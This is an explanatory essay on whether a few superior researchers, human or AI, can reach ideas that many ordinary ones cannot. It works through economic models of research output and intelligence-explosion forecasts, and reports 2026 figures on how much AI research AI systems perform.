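# Whether smarter researchers reach ideas that many ordinary researchers cannot

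## The question and the claims it contains

Artificial intelligence improves partly because companies buy more chips and partly because researchers have better ideas about how to use them. People have supplied most of those ideas so far, but AI systems now do a growing share of the research, and a company that owns such systems has to decide how to allocate computing power to them. Suppose it can run a thousand copies of an AI researcher about as good as a competent human or, for the same money, three or four copies of one better than any human who has ever lived. Which option would produce more discoveries in a year? Would either make discoveries that the other never would, however long it ran?

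People disagreed about this in human science long before the question arose for AI. Some think the deepest ideas come only to a few exceptional minds, and they would choose three or four such researchers over a thousand ordinary ones. Others think more researchers get more done, and they would choose the thousand. Most formal models of research are closer to the second view. They use an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and the ideas already found, and they usually treat effort as a single quantity. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) takes a similar approach when it notes that extra computing power lets the same software run more times in parallel, which for automated researchers is "akin to having more researchers". It also quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 started from individual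 ability instead. He imagined machines designing ever better machines, beginning with one that far surpasses "any man however clever".

The discoveries in question are algorithmic insights, which are ideas about how to build or train an AI system that get more capability from the same computing power. A clear example is the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Most earlier language networks read a text in order, one word at a time, and compressed what they had read into a running summary. They couldn't process word 500 until they had processed word 499, and by then they had often lost information about word 3. A transformer calculates directly how much each word in a passage bears on the others. During training it does this for all the words at once, which existing graphics chips could already do efficiently.

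In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts the transformer among a few "eureka!" moments that arrive years apart. It describes most progress in between as scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If Anthropic has the proportions right, a thousand competent copies of an AI model could do most of AI research, and the dispute concerns only the rare breakthroughs. Those may still matter a great deal, since Anthropic says every current frontier model uses the transformer.

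### Faster, more numerous or better

The usual terms for this choice come from chapter 3 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes three ways a system could exceed human intellect. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. In Bostrom's example, quoted in the blog post *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a brain emulation running at ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current cognitive system across many general domains. It does best on problems that break into parts its members can solve in parallel and check separately. The encyclopaedia entry *Quality superintelligence*, which draws on the book, describes a quality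 superintelligence as at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent".

The thousand copies resemble Bostrom's collective form on a small scale, and the three or four better ones resemble his quality form. The company could also buy one copy of the competent researcher running a thousand times faster. This differs from a thousand copies at normal speed because, if every step of a proof depends on the step before, extra colleagues help little, while a faster mind finishes sooner. But a fast mind still has to wait for everything outside itself. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the chapter, notes that the world would seem very slow to such a mind, and in AI research the world includes training runs that take weeks no matter how fast the researcher thinks.

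The same guide describes the quality form as able to do intellectual tasks "that humans just can't in practice". This could mean either that humans would need a million people and a century to do them, or that no number of people ever could.

### The speed, cost and access claims

People who say that better researchers find more may be making any of three claims. The speed claim is that better researchers find the same ideas sooner, and that enough ordinary researchers would match them. The numbers claim is that ordinary researchers could match better ones, but it would take an impractical number of them. The access claim is that better researchers find some ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would find.

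A little probability keeps these apart. Let *p* be the chance that one ordinary researcher finds a particular idea in a year of trying. If *n* of them try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The speed claim applies if *p* is, say, one in a thousand. A thousand researchers then have a 63 percent chance of success within the year, and five thousand have a better than 99 percent chance. The cost claim applies if *p* is more like one in a billion. A thousand researchers then have about one chance in a million, and it would take roughly a billion to reach 63 percent. The access claim is that *p* is exactly zero, so the chance of success is zero for any number of researchers.

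So the line between speed and cost depends on the budget, and it can move. A billion researcher-years is absurd for humans and might one day be affordable for software. No budget moves the line between cost and access. (The formula flatters the crowd in one way, because a thousand copies of one AI model will tend to try the same things and are not really independent. It shortchanges the crowd in another: people who pool partial results may find what none of them could find alone. The access claim therefore has to hold for the whole group and not merely for each member.)

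The speed claim would be much less plausible if a small group of better researchers kept its lead even after the field multiplied its ordinary researchers many times over and gave them the same data and computers. The cost claim can fail in two ways. If an ordinary team of affordable size reaches the idea a year or two later, the price was never prohibitive. If the success rate of ever larger teams stops rising before it reaches certainty, then something other than price is holding them back, because the cost claim implies that the rate should keep rising.

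The access claim looks like the easiest of the three to refute, since for any given idea it takes only one ordinary researcher who finds it independently. Failures alone can never confirm the claim, because they cannot show that *p* is zero rather than small. If a thousand independent attempts all fail, the usual 95 percent confidence bound still allows *p* to be as high as 0.3 percent, and at that rate a second thousand attempts would very probably include a success. Anyone who holds the access claim therefore needs another reason to think *p* is zero, such as cognitive closure, the inability of a kind of mind to form the concepts that some truth requires.

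There is a clever argument that *p* can never be zero. A contributor to the online discussion *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* points out that humans can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, very slowly, and asks whether a quality superintelligence is then anything more than a radically faster human. If not, the access claim reduces to the cost claim. But a person who performs one step a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of work by a computer that performs a quadrillion steps a second, so "never" is still a fair description for practical purposes. The argument also assumes that the person has the superior mind's program. Someone without it would first have to find it, which is a research problem of just the kind in dispute. The access claim is best read as a claim about what researchers discover by doing research, not about what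 someone could produce by following instructions they don't understand.

### One history, three readings

A hypothetical case shows how little a single success can prove. Two hundred competent researchers at a laboratory spend five years trying and failing to make language models learn from far less text. The laboratory then hires one researcher with a remarkable record, and eight months later she has a training method that works.

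If the speed claim is true, the two hundred researchers may just have been unlucky. Suppose ordinary researchers make a discovery of this kind once every 1,500 person-years on average. If discoveries arrive at random, a team that puts in 1,000 person-years has a 51 percent chance of finding nothing. Under the cost claim, the rate might be one in a million person-years, which makes failure 99.9 percent likely. Under the access claim, failure was certain. The five years without a discovery therefore favour access over speed by only about two to one, and they are almost no evidence for access over cost.

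Two details make the case harder to judge. The newcomer could read about five years of failed experiments before she began, so the people who ran them may deserve part of the credit for her success. And once she publishes, nobody can test whether the field's ordinary researchers would have found the method without her, because they all know it. If a rival laboratory staffed by ordinary researchers turned out to have found the same method without hearing of hers, that would refute the access claim for this idea. The length of the delay would give a rough idea of how much more work ordinary researchers needed.

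Real cases can be just as ambiguous. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with Anthropic's Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that machine checks had found no errors. But nobody could say whether mathematicians alone would have found a proof in ten more years, in ten thousand, or never.

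### What "better" means

All three claims compare better researchers with ordinary ones. Researcher quality here means how much useful research one person or AI system produces with given time and resources, whatever the cause. It depends partly on the ability that intelligence tests try to measure, but also on knowledge of the field, persistence with a problem through years of failure, and research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from their results. Resources such as computers, assistants and good colleagues also raise a researcher's output, so the definition compares researchers with equal resources. Real careers seldom allow that comparison, and some of a famous scientist's apparent quality may come from having a large budget.

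An AI system can be strong in some of these ingredients and weak in others to a degree that is rare in people. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same exercise of making code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. By April 2026 its Claude Mythos Preview averaged a speedup of about 52 times, while a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. But the company also reports large gaps between Claude and people in the judgement needed to choose goals. It is therefore hard to say whether such a system is a better researcher than a human without specifying which part of research is meant.

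Defining "better" by output also makes the access claim impossible to disprove. If "better" just means "found more", then an ordinary researcher who makes a great discovery counts as exceptional, and the discovery can't be evidence against the claim. A fair test requires deciding who counts as ordinary before the discovery, based on earlier work or some separate measure.

### How much of AI research machines did in late 2026

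The option of running many competent AI copies is already partly real. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August 2026, and that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, according to the definition quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully on its own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" in September. Its November update estimates that agents at OpenAI completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23 percent in March.

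These are the companies' own measurements, and OpenAI concedes that part of its rise may reflect which tasks researchers choose to hand over. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provided an outside check on Anthropic. It estimated that the company's pace of progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, largely as an assistant to human researchers, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR called most informative in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

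Completing research tasks is different from coming up with ideas. OpenAI's researchers in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. Their answers changed somewhat for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). One researcher credited Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, with key insights in their joint work. Another claimed the main idea but said it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Colleagues in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all their ideas, though one researcher at the company had "no confidence" that humans would keep their lead for much longer.

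## Models that count researchers as interchangeable

Economists had a formula for the rate of discovery long before any company had AI researchers to allocate. It goes back to the economist Charles Jones and his *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). It is an idea production function, and in one common notation it reads:

rate of new ideas = θ · S^λ · A^φ

Here *S* is the number of researchers and *A* is the stock of ideas already found. The constant θ (theta) scales the result to ideas per year. φ (phi) describes how the existing stock affects the search for more ideas. λ (lambda), the parallel exponent, describes how strongly progress rises with the number of researchers.

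φ can pull in either direction. If it is positive, old ideas make new ones easier to find, as calculus did for physics. If it is negative, earlier researchers have taken the easy ideas and left the hard ones. Several models before Jones's in effect set φ at 1, which implies that a country that doubled its researchers would double its growth rate for good. Jones argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this. In his version φ is below 1, and the stock of ideas grows in the long run at a rate of λ*n*/(1 − φ), where *n* is the growth rate of the number of researchers. If both exponents are 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 2 percent a year, ideas also grow by 2 percent a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate of ideas fades towards zero.

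Suppose again that λ is 0.5. Four times as many researchers then find ideas only twice as fast, because the square root of four is two. The usual explanation is duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". For example, when two laboratories race for the same patent, the loser may spend a year on something the other lab also invents. If researchers never duplicated each other's work, λ would be 1 and doubling their number would double the pace. λ would be 0 if they all did exactly the same work, so adding researchers would not increase the pace at all.

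A low λ could also reflect a fall in researchers' average ability. A field that expands quickly may have to hire less able people, which lowers output per head even if nobody repeats anyone's work. An estimate based on headcount alone can't separate this effect from duplication.

The equation has no term for researcher quality. One could add it by counting an able researcher as three ordinary ones in *S*, but that assumes three ordinary researchers could do the same work. As long as λ is above zero, enough researchers can reach any pace of discovery, and *A* is a single total that doesn't distinguish ideas only some people can find. Better researchers can be faster or cheaper in such a model, but it assumes the access claim is false, because a large enough group of ordinary researchers would find the same ideas.

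### Counting researchers by what they cost

Applying the equation to a real industry requires measuring *S*. The best-known attempt is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). As the OECD explains, they divide total spending on research and development by the wage of scientists in the country or industry being studied. The result, which they call the effective number of researchers, is the number of scientists the money would hire if all of it went on salaries.

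Suppose a laboratory spends $50 million a year in a country where scientists earn $250,000. It counts as having 200 effective researchers whether it employs 200 people and buys no equipment, employs 100 and spends the other half of its budget on computers, or employs ten stars at $5 million each.

A researcher's quality therefore counts only through her pay. Each star counts as twenty ordinary scientists because she is paid twenty times as much. Salaries at the top probably don't track discoveries exactly, since much of the benefit of a great idea goes to people who never employed its author. A star would still count as twenty if she did the work of a hundred, or if she had an idea that no number of colleagues would have had.

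With this measure, Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Everywhere they looked, research effort was rising and output per researcher was falling. The chip figure gives some support to people who would choose a thousand competent AI copies over a few better ones, because the industry kept doubling density by adding effort as ideas got harder to find. But it can't show whether a handful of those researchers made the steps that the others' work depended on, since the measure counts a dollar of salary the same whoever earns it.

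### From researchers to copies of an AI

The research group Forethought published two papers in 2025 that apply this approach to AI. In the first, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether AI that does all AI research would improve itself faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

In one toy model, identical AI systems each write one research paper a month. The papers make the systems more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them, and the extra systems write more papers. No system ever gets better at research. Suppose there is one system at first, and doubling efficiency takes two papers. After two months, the chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months to write them, and if the one after that takes eighteen, four systems need four and a half months, so progress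 slows down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it arrives after a month and a half, and if the number of papers required keeps rising by half each time, every later doubling comes sooner than the last. Progress speeds up when each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows down when it takes more.

Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson capture this with *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. Their main evidence is an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers and estimated *r* for computer vision at about 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the average quality of those researchers may have changed over the period.

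They also think new capabilities have contributed much more to software progress than efficiency has, but the toy model omits them. To account for capabilities, they say that a gain in capability "doubles" software if it raises the AI's cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would.

A definition of this kind does a great deal of work in the second paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Their equation is close to Jones's, with AI in place of people:

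pace of software progress = a · (labour^α · compute^(1−α))^λ · software^(1−β)

Labour is the thinking that AI systems do, and it grows in proportion to the quality of the software. Compute is the computing power available for testing research ideas, which Davidson and Houlden hold fixed. The constant *a* sets the scale, and β describes how much harder improvements become as software gets better. They set α, the weight on thinking as opposed to experiments, at 0.5, and λ at 0.6. When only the number of copies changes, its exponent is α times λ, or 0.3, so a thousand times as many copies make progress about eight times as fast.

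In this model, making researchers think faster speeds up research more than adding copies of them, because a fast mind doesn't duplicate its own work. In one rough calculation, Davidson and Houlden find that having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace by a factor of 2.8, while having each researcher think 30 times faster raises it by a factor of 5.5.

The equation must also account for smarter AI, which it can represent only as more copies. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that doubles its training efficiency and uses the gain to train a more capable model. They then ask how many doublings of the number of copies would have been equally useful. They estimate about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity, and settle on 2.

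Whether Davidson and Houlden's model predicts an intelligence explosion can depend on how it converts better researchers into an equivalent number of additional ones. They start from Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for *r* and double it to account for capability. They then raise it for improvements made after a model's initial training, lower it for fixed hardware and for returns that get worse over time, and finish at 1.2. If a doubling of training efficiency were worth only one doubling of copies, the same steps would end at 0.6, and their central case would change from acceleration to slowdown. An appendix estimates *r* without any capability gains and gets a figure between 1 and 2, but it leaves out the later reductions, which would take that figure below 1 too.

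### The price of a tenfold pace

Davidson gave a simpler version of the conversion in an online discussion of the paper, using numbers chosen to illustrate the method. He supposed that making every researcher one standard deviation (SD) more productive would speed up progress 1.5 times, the same as tripling the number of researchers.

If tripling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 1.5, then 3^λ = 1.5, and the parallel exponent λ is about 0.37. A tenfold pace takes about 5.7 steps of one SD, since 1.5^5.7 is about 10. Each step is equivalent to tripling the headcount, so matching that pace with ordinary researchers would take 3^5.7, or about 500, times as many as before.

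The increase in headcount needed for a given increase in pace is very sensitive to λ, as the table shows with everything else fixed. The third row uses Davidson's illustration, and the last uses the combined exponent from his paper with Houlden.

| Parallel exponent | Twice the pace | Ten times the pace | A hundred times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 46 | 2,200 |
| 0.37 | 6.5 | 500 | 260,000 |
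| 0.3 | 10 | 2,200 | 4.6 million |

If the exponent is 0.37, a laboratory can match a rival that works twice as fast by hiring six or seven times as many people, which a rich company might manage. To match one that works a hundred times as fast, it would need 260,000 times as many, more than any field could supply. The cost claim can therefore easily be true in a model of this kind, but the access claim can't, because every entry in the table is finite.

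If a company must choose between a thousand competent copies and four better ones, the four match the thousand only if each is worth 250 competent copies. In the illustration, that takes about five SDs. If research ability followed a bell curve, that would be roughly the gap between an average researcher and the best of several million.

### Whether the two errors cancel

Davidson was replying to a reader who doubted that the conversion made sense. The reader pointed out that the data show how progress in algorithms responds to more human researchers, and that there is almost no data on superhuman ones. A few months into an intelligence explosion, the best AI systems might make advances in a month that practically no number of humans working in parallel could match in that time.

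The reader supported this with a thought experiment about a clever person who could memorise and understand the whole internet. She would approach the tree of ideas from a new direction, and might find plenty of low-hanging fruit that was nearly impossible for everyone else to reach. The difficulty earlier researchers had in finding ideas would therefore be a poor guide to hers. Some models of research develop this image of fruit-picking into a theory.

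Davidson agrees that much of the progress, and probably most of it, would come from smarter AI rather than extra copies, and that perhaps no number of average people could match a super-genius. He avoids comparing the two directly by asking how many average people equal someone slightly above average, then taking another small step, and so on upwards. He calls two of the model's assumptions unrealistic: that gains in quality can be converted into extra copies, and that extra copies keep helping at the same rate however many there are. He hopes the resulting errors roughly cancel, because most of the model's copies stand for gains in quality, which may keep helping long after real copies would have stopped.

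The algebra supports him. After *k* steps of one SD, the model has 3^k times as many notional researchers, who together multiply the pace of progress by (3^k)^λ, which equals 1.5^k, so the headcount drops out. The forecast rests entirely on the assumption that each further SD speeds up progress by the same factor as the first, and it can hold even if 500 average researchers could not replace a team of geniuses.

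That assumption is hard to check beyond the human range. Suppose the first five steps, within the human range, each multiply the pace of progress by 1.5. If the next five do the same, progress after ten steps is 58 times as fast. If the next five each multiply it by 2 instead, the total is about 240, and if they each multiply it by only 1.1, the total is about 12. Data from human researchers would be identical in all three cases. The reader's thought experiment is a reason to expect the higher figure, because the first mind to reach a new level of ability finds ideas that nobody has already taken.

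Davidson's cross-check of his own numbers shows how uncertain they are. His median assumptions imply that ten times as much effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) makes researchers 4 times as productive. A second calculation, based partly on a survey of AI researchers for the *AI 2027* forecast, gave 2.2 times. At these rates, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would multiply productivity by 64 or by about 11. Davidson thought the gap might mean that he had given too much weight to quality. He also suspected that the second figure would have been higher if the calculation had compared the best researcher with the tenth best instead of the median.

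The errors may also fail to cancel because some of the gain does come as additional copies. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain in effective compute might bring 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. No hidden gain in quality offsets the assumption that adding these copies brings benefits without limit. Whether the errors cancel therefore depends on how the company divides its gains between smarter systems and more of them.

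Even if they do cancel, they cancel only in their effect on the pace of progress. The model gives the same result whether better researchers make an ordinary team's discoveries sooner or make discoveries that team never would. Davidson and Houlden say that they don't model superhuman AI that finds qualitatively new kinds of progress. That omission may be tolerable in a forecast of speed, but the reader's objection still applies to the claim that smarter researchers reach ideas many ordinary researchers cannot.

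### A ceiling on parallel work

Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, rejects the idea that extra copies always help. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he imagines a robot factory that wants to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it, because they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over. In Jones's equation, by contrast, a λ below 1 makes each extra engineer less useful than the last, but some enormous number of them would still finish within the ten minutes.

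Trammell adds a quantity he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever allows researchers to divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. It could be a simulator that lets engineers test many designs at once, or software that manages teams of AI agents. Effective research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current parallelization technology can absorb.

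Suppose an AI laboratory runs the thousand copies but can usefully absorb only 200 researchers, and λ is 0.37 up to that ceiling. The first 200 copies work about seven times as fast as one copy would, and the other 800 add nothing. No number of copies can reach a tenfold pace, which would take 500 copies without the ceiling. This resembles the access claim but is much weaker, because the copies may still find every one of the ideas if they have longer, and better tools may raise the ceiling in the meantime.

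Trammell gives two reasons to expect a ceiling in AI research. First, some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any single experiment. Second, a million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap and learn from one another's results. He expects AI systems to coordinate far more easily than people do, since new copies can start with everything the others know. That would raise the ceiling a lot but not remove it.

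How much the ceiling matters over time depends on how fast it rises. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the standard forecasts still hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an intelligence explosion happens later. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, historical estimates of *r* are of little use for predicting what happens when researchers are abundant.

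Unlike Davidson and Houlden, Trammell treats smarter AI separately from the number of researchers. If extra copies stop helping at some point but extra ability keeps helping, a company that has reached that point should spend its next dollar on ability. Better coordination also wouldn't make copies of one model less alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

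Another ceiling appears in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for the case where AI can do only some research tasks and people must do the rest. Write *m* for the share of tasks that AI can do and *L* for the amount of human labour. Let σ (sigma) measure how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another, with values below 1 meaning not easily. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity can't exceed

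L / (1 − m)^(1/(1−σ))

If σ is 0.5 and AI can do half the tasks, the limit is four times what the people could achieve alone. If AI can do 90 percent, the limit is a hundred times. Extra copies don't raise this limit, but a more capable model does, by taking over tasks that only people could do before.

Such a ceiling may not last long. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) found that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of other sectors' tasks led within six years to a singularity, when modelled growth becomes infinite.

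Nobody has yet measured the ceiling on parallel AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. Past some size, the extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. If the experimenters also ran small groups of a stronger model on the same problem, they could directly measure how many weaker copies one stronger copy is worth, and test whether that number stays finite as the problems get harder.

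## Models in which ability decides which ideas can be found

In Charles Jones's equation and the models built on it, enough weaker researchers can always match a stronger one. In other models, each researcher has a reach, which is the hardest idea they can find however long they search. If an idea is beyond the reach of everyone in a group, adding more people like them doesn't help.

### Picking apples

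Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, take the metaphor of low-hanging fruit literally. A robot and a person pick apples from the same tree. The robot, which stands for AI agents, picks fast but reaches only the lower branches. The person picks slowly and can reach every branch. After some spending on each, the share of ideas still unfound is:

h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

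Here *h* is the robot's height, measured as the share of ideas within its reach. Spending on people is *x*_H and spending on agents is *x*_A, and the two *r*'s are the rates at which each finds ideas. The first term counts the low ideas, which both can find, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can find. The exponentials mean that each unit of spending finds the same fraction of the ideas still within reach, so the search slows as they run out.

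Suppose *h* is 0.7, agents search at a rate of 1 and people at 0.1. If a company spends only on agents, one unit of spending leaves 56 percent of the ideas unfound, while the same unit spent on people would leave 90 percent. After about 3.04 units, 33 percent remain, and the company should switch to people. The formula for the switching point is:

(1/r_A) · ln[h(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − h)·r_H)]

With these numbers, that is the natural logarithm of 21, or 3.04. Agents still search ten times as fast at that point, but only a tenth of the remaining ideas are within their reach, so spending a little more would find equally many ideas either way. If the company doubles its spending on agents instead, 30 percent of the ideas remain unfound, and spending even more on agents won't reduce that share.

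| Total spending | Left, agents only | Left, people only | Left, agents then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 90% | 56% |
| 3.04 | 33% | 74% | 33% |
| 6.09 | 30% | 54% | 25% |
| 12 | 30% | 30% | 14% |
| 24 | 30% | 9% | 4% |

The agents lead early, but the people overtake them at about 12 units, when both have found 70 percent of the ideas. The people have found 70 percent of both the low and the high ideas, so an agent could still add the remaining 30 percent of the low ones. The agents have already found every low idea and cannot reach the high ones, so more agents would add nothing.

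For the same reason, doubling agent effort less than doubles the human effort it can match. In the example, 3 units of agent effort find as many ideas as 11 units of human effort, but 6 units of agent effort find only as many as 12. Cunningham and Shetty's rough estimates of what agents could add to a well-optimised algorithm in March 2026 range from a week to a month of professional work, and running the agent twice doesn't double the gain. Their employer, METR, has since introduced a measure of the spending level at which agents become more expensive than people, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

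A new AI model with a height of 0.8 would clear another tenth of the tree and then stop too. Each generation of agents therefore gives a one-time jump, and people then continue at the same proportional pace as before. Most other models of AI research predict a lasting acceleration because they combine all ideas into a single total, whereas the apple model has separate totals for low and high ideas.

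The company choosing between a thousand competent copies and four better researchers can use the same equation, with the copies in place of the robot. Suppose each copy searches at a rate of 1 per year and each better researcher at 0.1. The thousand copies find nearly all of the 70 percent of ideas they can reach within a week. The four better researchers take three years to find as many, but then continue to find more. The choice depends on what the company wants and how long it can wait.

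Cunningham and Shetty's model doesn't prove the access claim, because they assume that agents have no chance above their height. They also assume that finding one idea never makes another easier to find, though they write that in practice human discoveries make room for agents to discover more.

They cite cases in which agents improved well-studied algorithms and then ran into diminishing returns, such as Google's AlphaEvolve and the researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch. The broader record is harder to interpret. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no clear acceleration in public data on seven optimisation problems. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. Reports of security flaws rose sharply over the same period, with the encryption library OpenSSL disclosing 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. Security may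 have many discoveries within easy reach and optimisation few, but METR also suggests that people may have spent far more on finding flaws, and that AI companies may be keeping their own algorithmic discoveries secret. Even if the model is right, such data might not show separate jumps, because companies release new AI models so often that the jumps would blur together.

### When the harvest makes the robot taller

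If the tree is AI research itself, picked apples can make the next robot taller. In the version of the model that allows this, each generation of agents picks everything within its reach, and the next generation's height is

c · (ideas harvested so far − a minimum)

where *c* converts ideas into height. Until people have harvested the minimum, no useful robot exists.

Whether the agents can then keep growing by themselves depends on how densely ideas are packed just above them. Write *f*(*h*) for that density, scaled so that it averages 1 over the part of the tree people can reach. On a tree that people have not touched, growth sustains itself if

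f(h) · c > 1

Suppose *c* is 1 and something raises the agents' height by 0.01. If the density there is 1.5, the new band holds 1.5 percent of all ideas. Finding them raises the next generation by 0.015, and the one after that by 0.0225. If the density is 0.8, the later rises shrink to 0.008, then 0.0064, and the total, including the first rise, never exceeds 0.05. Growth is harder to sustain if people have already found some of the band's ideas. If they have found half, the product of *c* and the density has to exceed 2.

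Agents could therefore move quickly through a part of the tree with many ideas and stall at a part with few, even if there are plenty more higher up. People could get them moving again by picking ideas from the higher branches, because human discoveries also count towards the harvest. A few researchers with greater reach might then matter far more than their share of the ideas suggests.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe another way progress might speed up only for a while, which they call a growth spurt. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one, it can at most halve the total cost. They also estimate roughly that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in Epoch's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The actual figure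 has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising. This calculation treats capability as a single number, so it would not reveal a sparse band ahead.

### Geniuses and routine workers

In the apple model, people and robots do the same kind of searching. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) instead has two types of worker: routine workers, who apply existing knowledge, and geniuses, who create new knowledge.

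In one model, questions lie along a line, and only the answer to a question in the middle is known. A routine worker answers a nearby question by guessing that its answer is about the same as the known one. The guess gets riskier with distance, and its average value at distance *d* is 1 − *d*/*q*. Beyond distance *q*, a guess does more harm than good, so the worker gives no answer. A genius can work out the exact answer to any question, but the effort required rises with the square of the distance, so the net value is 1 − η*d*².

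If *q* is 0.25 and η (eta) is 2, the routine worker's answer at distance 0.1 is worth 0.6 and the genius's is worth 0.98, so using the genius adds 0.38. At distance 0.25, the routine worker adds nothing and the genius's answer is worth 0.875. At distance 0.5, the farthest point on the line, the genius's answer is worth only 0.5. A manager with few geniuses should therefore assign them to questions at the edge of what routine workers can answer, where they add the most, and leave the most distant questions alone.

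This advice changes when AI geniuses are plentiful. Agrawal and colleagues assume that an AI genius's costs rise with distance at least as steeply as a human genius's. The human advantage over AI is then largest on the most distant questions, so human geniuses move to those and AI takes the questions nearer the middle. Once managers can reassign everyone, AI completely replaces routine workers if its cost parameter is no more than 1/*q*². In the example, this threshold is 16, eight times the human genius's cost parameter.

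The paper limits routine workers less strictly than height limits the robot. At distance 0.3, a routine worker could still guess, and the guess might be close. The worker keeps quiet because in the model a bad answer is worse than none. If answers were easy to check, as they often are when the answer is a program meant to run faster, bad guesses would do little harm. Workers could then confirm an answer at distance 0.2 and build on it to reach one at distance 0.4.

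In the model, a large group can't reach a distant idea through many small, checked steps, because routine workers never establish new knowledge and a genius's answer disappears once someone has used it. Adding routine workers doesn't help, because they would all make the same best guess from the same known answer. The model is useful for deciding who should answer which question today, but not for settling whether a large group could reach a distant idea this way in practice.

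### How much more intelligence helps

Greater ability may also fail to speed up research because something else holds the research back. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025, not the Charles Jones of the earlier equation) studies this possibility by dividing research into tasks that all contribute to the result. People can do every task, and machines can do some of them. Jones asks what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are, a phrase he borrows from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

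The answer depends on σ, the previous section's measure of how easily one task can make up for another. Benjamin Jones writes it in a different form, and his central case corresponds to a σ of 0.5. If machines account for a share *s* of research spending and become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)^(1/(1−σ))

If *s* is one third, as he often assumes, the factor is only 2.25. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need microscopes or particle accelerators, the factor falls to 1.44.

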